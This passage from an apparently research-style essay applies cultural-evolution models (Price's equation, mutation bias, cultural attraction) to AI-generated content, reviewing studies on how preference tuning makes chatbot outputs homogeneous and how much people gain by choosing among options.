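For songs, z could be any measurable trait, such as complexity. A song's fitness, w, is the number of later songs it influences. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation of songs to the next, and w̄ is the average fitness, which only sets the scale. The selection term is the covariance, cov(w, z), which is positive if more complex songs have more influence. The last term, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between later songs and the songs they came from, with more weight given to influential songs.

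Price's equation splits a change into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation follows from the definitions alone. It is therefore always true, but it can't predict what people will choose next.

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA the same way whatever its content. People copy less reliably, and they tend to change what they learn in consistent directions. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. Elaborate songs brought prestige, so their singers attracted more learners. But the learners forgot some of the surprising parts and filled the gaps with something more obvious. The songs became simpler in every generation,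 even though the singers kept favouring elaborate ones.

### When AI alters what people pass on

A chatbot could have the same effect as the forgetful singers. Suppose half of the Black Forest cake recipes in circulation include kirsch, a cherry brandy. People like those better, so they share a kirsch recipe 1.1 times as often as one without it. A chatbot rewrites each recipe before it reaches the next person. It drops the kirsch from 2% of the recipes that include it and never adds kirsch to the others.

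In this example, people's preference, s, is 0.10 and the rate of alteration, u, is 0.02. If a recipe scores 1 with kirsch and 0 without, the average score is the share of recipes with kirsch, p. The selection term is s × p(1 − p), or 0.025, and the transmission term is −u(1 + s)p, or −0.011. Dividing their sum, 0.014, by the average fitness of 1.05 gives a rise of about 1.3 percentage points, so 51.3% of recipes have kirsch after one round.

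The share keeps rising but never reaches 100%. As kirsch recipes become common, there are fewer others for them to displace, so selection has less effect. Meanwhile, the chatbot has more kirsch recipes to alter. The two terms cancel out when

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s

With these numbers, kirsch recipes settle at 78%. If the chatbot instead drops the kirsch from 5% of them, they settle at 45%, even though people like kirsch as much as before. Once that share reaches s/(1 + s), about 9.1%, kirsch recipes die out, whereas without the chatbot they would have taken over completely.

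People's choices still have an effect at the 5% rate, since they keep kirsch in 45% of recipes. If people chose at random which recipes to pass on, even a tiny rate of alteration would eventually remove all the kirsch. But a population that started with kirsch in every recipe would still lose it from more than half of them, against everyone's preference.

The example makes the loss more severe than it would be in real life because nobody ever puts the kirsch back. A cook who notices that it is missing can add it, and old cookbooks still list it. If people restored the kirsch to even a few recipes in each round, it would never disappear completely. People might also value kirsch recipes more as they became rare.

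### When one variant arrives first

A generator can also influence the outcome without altering anything, by producing one kind of variant much more often than another. In *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, Stoltzfus (2018) compares two restaurants to show when this matters. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. At a sushi conveyor, the customer accepts or rejects each dish as it passes. If salmon comes round five times as often as tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon.

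Yampolsky and Stoltzfus turned this into a model of mutation in 2001. When new variants are rare and arrive one at a time, the odds that X becomes established before Y are

(how often X arrives ÷ how often Y arrives) × (X's chance of catching on ÷ Y's chance of catching on)

If a generator offers X ten times as often as Y, but Y is three times as likely to catch on when people meet it, the odds that X becomes established first are 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 to 1. That is a probability of about 77%, even though people like Y better.

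Stronger selection doesn't necessarily help. In one set of simulations, Stoltzfus gave one variant twice the advantage of the other, then increased both advantages 200-fold. The outcome hardly changed, because only the ratio between the advantages mattered. By the same reasoning, if listeners became keener on both X and Y by the same factor, they would still end up with X as often as before. To get Y more often, they would have to become keener on Y relative to X.

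Laboratory bacteria behave much as the model predicts. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on two strains that had to adapt to losing the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through mutations in various genes. The first strain had a spot in its DNA where that mutation arose unusually often. When researchers removed the spot, the strain stopped relying on the mutation, and when they added it to the other strain, that strain began to rely on the mutation too. In another experiment, on antibiotic resistance, the two most common winning mutations had only middling fitness.

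But the bias disappeared from Stoltzfus's simulations when both variants were present at the start, even if each made up only 0.5% of the population. Selection then nearly always established the better one. Cano and colleagues report that the influence of the bias also fades as new mutations become more plentiful. This is encouraging for human choice, because generators produce so much that both X and Y probably exist somewhere. But people also have to be able to compare them, which is easier on a search page with a dozen recipes, something like a buffet, than in a stream of songs that plays one after another, which is closer to the conveyor.

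The advantage of becoming established first also isn't always permanent. If every series of improvements leads to the same best result, a bias affects only the steps along the way and how long they take. But it can change the result itself if early steps affect which later steps are improvements. A listener who discovers Y next year can switch to it. But if musicians have meanwhile built a whole genre on X, with its own venues and ways of playing, it will be much harder for Y to catch on.

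A lean in AI output could even be useful. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes experiments in which Deepa Agashe and colleagues changed the kinds of mutation that arose in *E. coli* bacteria. Strains that produced normally rare kinds had a wider range of beneficial mutations available, while those that exaggerated the bacteria's usual bias had far fewer, by up to a factor of ten. If culture works similarly, an AI system with habits unlike ours might find good things that people had rarely tried, as AlphaGo did with its unusual moves. A system that exaggerated our habits would be more likely to run out of good ideas.

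### Do people copy culture or remake it?

Claidière and colleagues' objection to DarwinTunes is part of an old dispute about whether selection or alteration does more to shape human culture. Lewens calls the two sides the California and Paris schools. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, the best-known members of the California school, emphasise that people learn selectively, for example by copying successful neighbours or the majority. Dan Sperber, of the Paris school, argued that people rarely copy. Instead, they take in what someone else has made, then use their own knowledge and habits of mind to make something similar.

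*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) uses "Cinderella" to illustrate cultural attraction, the Paris school's main idea. Nobody retells the story word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are memorable. Sperber called such forms attractors. The term describes the pattern without explaining it, so researchers still have to find out what makes the coach easy to remember.

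*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "convergent transformation" for changes that tend in a particular direction as one cultural item gives rise to another, and compares it to mutation bias. For instance, when Hawaiian borrows English words, t, d, s, z and g all become k to fit Hawaiian's sounds. In the paper's simulations, convergent transformation could bring populations of cultural items to a stable form without any selection or faithful copying.

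They also tested whether faithful copying would keep culture from changing. In a version of the simulation without selection, some items changed in a consistent direction and the rest picked up small random errors. The smaller the errors, the more strongly the population stayed where the consistent changes had taken it. So being able to share an exact copy with one click may not protect a text much. If nobody prefers the original, occasional rewrites in one direction can still determine how the text ends up.

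Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) found a similar result with people in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*. They ran 30 chains of 13 volunteers. Each volunteer learned made-up words for colours from examples, then labelled 330 colours, and the next volunteer learned from those labels. Like Kirby's experiments with artificial languages, this one involved no selection, yet many chains that started with random labels ended with colour-naming systems like those of real languages.

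If each learner in a chain learns from the previous one's output and guesses in proportion to how likely they think each possibility is, then mathematically, a long enough chain ends up reflecting what the learners expected before they saw any examples, regardless of where it started. A chatbot isn't exactly such a learner, but a story passed through the same chatbot again and again, with nobody choosing between versions, would probably come to reflect the chatbot's habits more than the original author's.

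The two schools now agree on much. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, reports a consensus that culture involves both preservation and transformation. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, agrees with Sinclair and colleagues that the balance varies by domain, contrasting violins with bloodletting, and argues that researchers have to measure it in each case.

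The sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from circles in the 10th century to f-shapes in the 18th, which greatly improved the sound. The changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of workmanship, and makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. When two 19th-century makers tried to design better violins from scientific principles, theirs sounded worse. Bloodletting, by contrast, was useless as medicine but arose independently in many societies. In experiments, stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting as people retold them, presumably because the idea came naturally to them.

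Some disagreement remains about how people pass on culture. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) tells critics of the Paris school that people do so mainly by arguing, communicating and deciding whom to trust. Faithful copying need not be the purpose of any of these.

The bloodletting case also shows that a human lean can do harm. People's habits of retelling spread a harmful treatment for centuries, and a chatbot that left it out of medical advice would help them. But Nettle points out that human habits of mind also make people somewhat resistant to practices that stray too far from what helped our ancestors survive. If chatbots did most of the retelling, culture would keep this protection only to the extent that the chatbots had learned the same habits.

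### Can strong preferences override the lean?

People who emphasise selection have a good reply in a 2002 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, in which selection always determined the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain the model with beliefs about the moon. Some people think the moon is a being with intentions, others think it is a big rock, and anyone with a view in between drifts towards one of these because mixed views aren't very coherent. If people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who lean towards the rock view, everyone eventually believes the moon is a rock. This happens even if the pull towards the other belief is much stronger, as long as at least one person starts out close enough to the rock view.

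Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that the model made it easy for selection to determine the outcome, because the belief that selection favoured was already an attractor. If people most admired a mixed view, they would still end up with one of the two extremes, and selection would only influence which one. They also objected that the model assumed the pull always worked, whereas real people sometimes drift the other way. When the pull is less certain, the outcome depends on how strong the pull and selection each are. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing, and it seems right for AI too. Suppose listeners most like songs halfway between folk and techno, but generators keep turning such songs into one or the other. Listeners might then decide whether folk or techno dominates, but get little of the music they like best.

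If people care strongly about something and AI systems change it only occasionally, people's choices should still largely prevail. Suppose people passed on recipes with kirsch twice as often as those without. If a chatbot dropped the kirsch from 5% of the recipes that had it in each round, 90% of all recipes would still end up with kirsch. The chatbot would have to drop it from half of them in every round to make it disappear. The lean is more dangerous to things that people prefer only slightly, such as a turn of phrase or a regional spelling.

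How often people choose matters as much as how strongly they feel. With the original 10% preference and 2% alteration rate, kirsch remained in 78% of recipes. If people make three rounds of choices for each time the chatbot rewrites a recipe, the share rises to 92%. If the chatbot rewrites a recipe three times for each round of choices, the share falls to 35%, and with five rewrites kirsch disappears. Violin makers and buyers chose repeatedly over centuries, with only small accidental changes between choices. A text that one AI system drafts, a second summarises and a third translates may change several times before anyone can choose between versions.

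Mesoudi also ran a simulation in which selection favoured increasingly effective practices while people's habits pulled them back towards a simple, intuitive one. With both forces at work, traditions built up for a while and then collapsed back to the simple practice. Someone who looked at only one point in time might therefore conclude that selection had overcome habit, even though the effect wouldn't last.

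### What researchers would need to measure

We can't tell which force is responsible by watching culture change. Nettle also simulated songs that became simpler because people preferred simple songs, and songs that became simpler only because learners forgot things. The results looked almost identical to those from the simulation in which singers preferred elaborate songs. If stories become more cheerful over the next decade, it may be because readers want cheerful stories, or because chatbots are making stories cheerful despite what readers want.

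Two experiments by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas suggest how to tell the effect of retelling from the effect of selection. In one, people read stories and retold them to the next person. In the other, they chose which stories to read and pass on but couldn't change them. Disgusting material did better in both, but only selection removed the less disgusting material entirely.

To adapt this for AI, researchers could ask several chatbots to retell the same sad and cheerful stories, and count how often each kind turned into the other. Readers who didn't know which versions were original could then choose which ones to pass on. These two steps would give values for u and s. The researchers could also alternate the steps for many rounds and check whether the share of sad stories settled at the value the formula gives. Using several chatbots matters because opposite leans could partly cancel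 out, while a lean they all shared would add up.

Outside the laboratory, researchers would also need to know how often people change a text when they pass it on themselves. Acerbi and Mesoudi cite a study of posts that social media users had to copy and paste by hand, in which 11% of copies contained a change. Some changes were political. A post saying that nobody should die because they can't afford health insurance became, among conservatives, one saying that nobody should die because the government is involved in health care. The 11% includes every kind of change, so the rate for any particular one was presumably lower. Comparing that particular rate with the rate for chatbots would show whether AI had added a new lean or replaced a human one.

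The Price equation works best when researchers can tell which earlier item each new one came from. That is easy if someone pastes a recipe into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. It is much harder for a song from a generator trained on an enormous number of songs. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning about such cases that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all.

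When a generator produces work from scratch, counting how often each kind reaches people may be more practical. A streaming service could record how often listeners come across each kind of song and how often they save it when they do. It could then show some listeners the rarer kind next to the common one. If many more of them chose the rarer kind when they could compare the two, it had been scarce partly because of the order in which songs reached listeners.

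## How much can people gain by picking from what an AI system offers?

People who can compare several versions side by side usually do better than people who take the first one. The gain depends on how many versions they see, how much the versions differ, and how well people can judge them. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the gain.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose the baker asks a chatbot for Black Forest cake recipes. If she baked them all, her scores would follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of four recipes would score about 60 points, because the best of four independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 would be 2.51 standard deviations above it, at about 75 points. Extra recipes add little after that, and she would need about 1,000 to reach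 82 points.

"Independent" means that knowing the quality of one recipe doesn't help her predict the quality of the next. Recipes from one chatbot may not be independent. If they all use the same method for the sponge and it comes out dry in her oven, they will all disappoint her. She can gain only from the ways in which the recipes differ. If the scores of any two recipes in her option set (the variants she actually sees) have a correlation of ρ, her gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent recipes. For a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.447, so the best of 100 recipes is only 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, barely better than the best of four independent ones.

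She also has to pick before she has baked anything. The full formula is

expected gain = r × √(1 − ρ) × E(n)

Here E(n) is the average advantage of the best of n independent options, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between her judgement of the recipes and their actual quality. If r is 0.5, picking the recipe that looks best to her out of 100 similar ones gains her 5.6 points.

Similarity probably reduces her gain by more than this, because small differences are harder to judge. Suppose r is 0.8 when the recipes are independent. If she makes errors of the same size with similar recipes, r falls to about 0.51. She would then gain less than 6 points by picking from 100 similar recipes, compared with more than 8 by picking from four independent ones.

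Developers can make up for some of this by improving the average. Suppose training makes the chatbot's average recipe 10 points better but leaves the recipes as alike as in the example. With perfect judgement, someone who looks at four recipes would get about 65 points instead of 60, while someone who looks at 100 would get about 71 instead of 75. The two chatbots do equally well at 17 or 18 recipes. The same training can therefore help people who want something decent quickly but hurt those who are willing to search.

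The bell curve is a simplification. If a few songs are far better than all the others, the gain from a long search is larger than these numbers. But people can't find a song that the generator never produces, however long they search.

### Why generators repeat themselves

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of mostly human writing, and at that stage it can continue a story in a great many ways. Developers then usually apply preference tuning, which means training it on human or machine judgements of which outputs are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain why this makes the outputs more alike. In a standard kind of preference tuning, the model that training aims for follows this rule:

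new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality ÷ β)

Quality is the part of the raters' score that reflects how good the answer is, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Suppose raters score happy endings 0.2 higher than sad ones on average, and β is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a happy ending by e², or about 7.4, so the raters' slight preference strongly skews what everyone else sees.

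The exponent γ depends on what Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. It equals 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias, so if raters have no such bias, γ is 1 and has no effect. If γ were 5, a joke that was originally twice as likely as an equally good one would become 32 times as likely.

To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. Raters tended to call an answer more helpful if an untuned model gave it a higher probability, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the untuned model used. Some of this may be a preference for clear writing, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

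Developers usually train a model on example answers before preference tuning, and this earlier step, called supervised fine-tuning, can also reduce variety. When Zhang and colleagues had one family of open models write poems, a score for variety fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after preference tuning. Researchers disagree about which step reduces variety more. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that found supervised fine-tuning to be a major source of the loss, while *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. Both may be right, since supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Yun, An and colleagues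 found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers that structure a conversation also make a chatbot's answers more alike.

AI-written stories often involve a lighthouse and a character named Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after the initial training.

### One model, asked many times

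In the best-known measurements, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 language models. Software turned the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with a score near 1 for answers that mean almost the same thing. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

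That comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different ideas, but the software scores them as fairly similar because both are short metaphors about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, the typical score was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that about 61% of their pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea. The correlation of 0.8 in the baker's example is a different measure, because it concerned how good the recipes were rather than how similar they sounded.

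Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but dropped them as a comparison because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

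*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, although the people were eight of the researchers themselves. It counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. In ten tries, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight researchers named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints.

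If repeats add nothing, ten answers from GPT-4o are equivalent to about three independent ones. The best of three independent options is 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

Larger models tended to repeat answers more often. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the smallest gave an average of 6.74 different answers in ten tries and the largest 3.20. The larger models were more useful to someone who wanted only one answer, but their usefulness fell faster as people asked for more. The baker faced the same trade-off between a better average and a wider choice.

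The models in *NoveltyBench* date from early 2025 or before. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) tested newer models against a better human comparison. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and popular stories that people had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers had little chance to copy. Ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. Judges compared each story with two others and decided which of the two had the more similar plot.

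For Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, a second story by the same model won about 80% or more of these comparisons. For human stories, a second human story won 30.8%, less than it would have if authorship made no difference. Software made most of the judgements, but it agreed with human judges 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

Human stories were often closer to a machine's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel explain this by saying that the leading models write something like an average human story, much as the centre of a city is closer to most suburbs than the suburbs are to one another. A reader who likes typical stories may be very happy with what these models write, but one who wants an unusual story will gain little by asking the same model again.

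### Different models, similar answers

Using several chatbots would help if their answers differed, but Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from the same one, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The objection about answers to the same request also applies to these averages, but it doesn't explain why such long phrases match.

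Models from different companies may also be becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. The average distance between answers from different companies' models (0 means identical) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as a single answer, so if newer models write longer lists, which overlap more, that could explain part of the larger fall.

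The prospects are slightly better for pictures. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) reports that when GPT-Image-2 drew "marriage" three times, it kept using rings and hearts, and for "freedom" it repeated open arms or released birds. Other models drew the same ideas differently. Three pictures of each idea are too few to show how much variety someone would gain by switching models, but they do show that different companies' models don't always use the same clichés.

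When models pass work to each other and no person chooses among the outputs, those outputs can become similar even from very different starting points. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture. The first model then drew the new description, and the loop continued for 100 rounds. They ran this loop 700 times, with varied starting prompts and seven settings for randomness. The pictures converged on 12 stock motifs, including palatial interiors and lighthouses in storms, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". They found the same tendency with other pairs of models.

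The picture loops resemble the part of the DarwinTunes experiment in which musical loops bred without human ratings. They show where the pictures go without human choice, and so what people's choices would have to work against. They don't show whether someone who picked a favourite picture in each round could have avoided the lighthouses.

### Many people, one model

An AI system can give each person a wide choice while giving the whole population little variety, or the reverse. Suppose a thousand bakers use the same chatbot, and it gives them all the same ten very different recipes. Each baker has a good choice, but together they have only ten recipes to pass on and improve. If the chatbot instead gave each baker ten versions of a single recipe, and a different recipe to each baker, the population would have plenty of variety, but no baker would have much to choose from.

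Experiments have found that people who use the same AI system produce more similar work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from AI. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those of writers without AI, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues also found that people produced more similar ideas when they used ChatGPT.

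In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each writer had a good reason to take the AI's idea, because it made her story better, but she couldn't see that the others were writing something similar. If companies train new systems on the work that people picked, the range of ideas may shrink further.

### Getting more variety out of a model

The easiest remedy is to change the request. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, the user asks for perhaps five answers and a probability for each. A tuned model tends to give the most typical response to a request. If the user asks for one joke, that response is the model's most typical joke, but if the user asks for a range of jokes, it is a varied set, closer to what the model learned before tuning.

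In one example from their paper, the model had to write stories that began with "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanished from her home. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about an email from an old friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

In creative writing tasks, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In the open models that wrote poems, it kept about 66.8% of the variety from before tuning, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. Larger models benefited more. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges' ratings of pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01, while their ratings of stories rose only from 2.74 to 3.06.

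Much of this may come from asking for several answers at once. Jokes scored 2.93 when the model was asked for a list without probabilities, although adding probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse.

People can also keep asking for something different. In *NoveltyBench*, this made the answers of three leading models of the time roughly as varied as those of the eight researchers, as long as the earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Instructing models to give unique answers helped only slightly. But when D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, the new stories were still much more like each other than like human ones. The two results are compatible because naming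 another car is easier than inventing another kind of plot.

More elaborate instructions can also change the wording without producing many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the spread of their metaphors nearly tripled, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas less than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that increase could easily have been chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern for inventions. Creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models kept proposing digital technology.

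Many models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their choice of words is. D K and Hatzel found that changing this setting barely affected how similar the stories were once a model had been preference-tuned.

Developers could instead change the training, so that users wouldn't have to know any tricks. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways, such as keeping good but rare answers in the training data, giving unusual answers more weight, or rewarding surprise as well as usefulness. In a test with a small model, *Sample What You Say* (2026) measured the gap between how often the model gave each answer and how often it was supposed to. Training closed 36% of the gap and verbalized sampling 12%. Training may have less of an advantage in large models, where verbalized sampling works better.

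A chatbot could also use details about each person, such as the baker's oven, her allergies and her grandmother's recipe. This might make different people's results less alike, and a recipe that suits her oven is an improvement. But these details wouldn't by themselves give her a wider choice, because all ten of her recipes could still be variations on her grandmother's.

*NoveltyBench* acknowledges that more variety isn't always better. Someone who asks a medical question wants the right answer every time. For songs and stories, the remedies show that tuned models can still produce much of what they rarely offer. Whether people see it depends largely on whether they ask for it or the company has made it the default.

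### When AI replaces people's own efforts

People also choose how to use AI, and those choices affect how much variety anyone has to pick from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of substitute users, who let AI produce most of the work, and complement users, who take its suggestions but do most of the work themselves.

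In the model, everyone tries to learn a skill from the best performer they can find. Most people end up worse than the person they copied, by an amount we can call the loss. But results vary, and the amount of variation is the spread. Now and then somebody surpasses the best performer, and the next generation learns from that person. If everyone in a population of N people can learn from the best, the distribution that Zhong and colleagues use implies that, in each generation,

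improvement of the best performer = spread × (ln N + 0.58) − loss

This is the best-of-n idea applied to a whole population. Using AI reduces the loss, because it helps people do competent work, but it also reduces the spread. In the main comparison, complement use cut the loss by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitute use halved both. According to the formula, halving both makes the best performer improve half as fast.

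The population of substitute users did better at first because the typical person was more competent, but the population of complement users overtook it after 18 generations. When both kinds of user lived in one population and people copied the habits of those who were doing better, substitute use took over completely. Each person who switched gained immediately, while the loss of variety harmed everyone who came later.

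Complement use could outcompete substitute use if people were divided into groups and learned mostly from their own group. This gave a group of complement users time to become more successful than other groups, whose members then began to copy it, before substitute use spread into it. In one set of simulations, this worked reliably only if more than 90% of contacts were within the group, which is probably unrealistic for people connected by the internet.

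Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. It assumes that AI narrows the range of results, and that it does so more for substitute users, so the model can't be evidence for either claim. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning, and it assumes everyone uses the same AI system. Still, it describes how the argument about human choice could fail without anyone being fooled. In the model, people pick what works best for them, and their choices leave later generations with less to pick from.

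### Can users widen the range themselves?

Most experiments on variety compare answers to the same request. Defenders of human choice can fairly object that people ask chatbots for different things. A baker may want a dairy-free cake that uses cherries from her garden and will survive a two-hour drive. Few other people will ask for exactly that, so her recipe will differ from other people's.

The objection seems right when people add content of their own. Rewording a request does little. *NoveltyBench* found that paraphrasing had only a slight effect, and Jiang and colleagues found that different wordings of the same request could produce identical passages. Adding new content makes more difference, as the experiment by Li and colleagues shows.

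Researchers had chains of contributors write short stories in six steps. The first contributor made a plan, the second wrote a draft, and the others reviewed and revised it twice. All-AI chains produced stories that readers found more creative than those from all-human chains, but less varied. The researchers then gave a person one of the four roles and left the rest to AI.

When a person made the plan, the stories varied a good deal more and stayed as creative as those from the all-AI chains. The later AI steps tended to keep and elaborate on what was already there, so an unusual plan survived. When a person did the revising, variety also increased, but the stories became less creative. When a person only reviewed the draft and AI made the changes they suggested, variety increased much less.

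People can also prompt repeatedly. If the baker picks the best of four recipes, asks for four variations on it, and repeats this ten times, she could in theory gain about 10 standard deviations, far more than from any single list she could read. Picbreeder's users turned blobs into images of butterflies this way. It works only if the recipes vary as much in each round as in the one before, and if the chatbot doesn't keep making them more like its usual Black Forest cake.

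So a determined user can escape much of the sameness, but partly by helping to make the work herself. Her plan, her cherries and her ten rounds of requests add variation that the generator didn't produce unprompted. The original argument was meant to hold even if people added no variation and only chose among the results. Most of the audience for many songs and stories is in that position, since someone listening on a streaming service can skip a finished song but can't ask for a different chorus.

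## How much power does the maker of the options have over the chooser?

A listener who can only play or skip songs depends on whoever decides which songs reach her. Political scientists and economists studied this kind of power long before AI systems wrote songs, mostly in town politics and school budgets.

### Keeping things off the list

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American researchers disagreed about who ran their country's towns. Many political scientists looked at contested decisions, saw different groups win on different issues, and concluded that power was widely spread.

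In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that some power never shows up in a decision. A group that can limit public debate to harmless questions doesn't need to win any votes. They give the example of a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits through it in silence. A count of the votes would show no disagreement. As *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* (2016) summarises the argument, a whole town could work like this, with apparently open democratic debate inside an elitist structure.

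Listening figures have the same weakness as vote counts. They can show that people prefer one AI-made song to another, but if a generator never makes songs in an unusual rhythm, the figures can't show how many people would have liked them.

### Take it or leave it

Bachrach and Baratz described this power but gave no way to calculate it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) calculated it for a simple case in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, they get the fallback, a level of spending fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the setter.

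The model also works for a single listener. Suppose she wants 50% of the songs on a music station to be new to her. The company running it wants 100%, because it generates the new songs itself and pays no royalties on them. She dislikes too many new songs as much as too few, so she judges a station by how far its share of new songs is from 50%.

If the only other station plays 20% new songs, it is 30 points away from what she wants. The company can offer her a station with 80%, which is also 30 points away, and she will accept it (the model assumes that people say yes when they are indifferent). If the other station plays 40%, the company can't go above 60%. If the other station plays only songs she already knows, the company can get its full 100%. For any fallback from 0 to 50,

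highest offer she accepts = 100 − fallback

She chooses freely each time, yet the station she accepts is exactly as far from her wishes as the one she turns down, so the company keeps the whole benefit of the deal. Her right to refuse guarantees only that she won't end up with anything worse than her fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that voters may even be better off if the superintendent can raise some taxes without asking them. A rejected budget then still leaves the schools with some money, so the superintendent can't threaten voters with having no schools. In Oregon, the fallback budget was based on what a district had spent in 1916, plus 6% for each year since. Two districts that wanted similar schools could have very different fallbacks, so Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model there.

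The model assumes that the setter knows exactly what people want. A superintendent may have to guess and leave some margin for error, but a streaming company with years of listening records can guess more accurately. The model also assumes that the setter has no rivals. If another company offered the listener a station with 70% new songs, she would leave the one with 80%, and the first company would have to go below 70% to win her back. If both companies cared more about keeping her than about royalties, they would undercut each other until both offered close to 50%. She could also improve her fallback by making her own playlist. If it had 35% new songs, no company could get her to accept more than 65%.

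But other people's choices can make her fallback worse. If the station with 40% new songs loses its audience and closes, only the one with 20% is left, and the company can raise its offer from 60% to 80% even though her taste hasn't changed. Something similar may be happening in the image market that Goldberg and Lam studied, where AI crowded out some of the pictures made without it.

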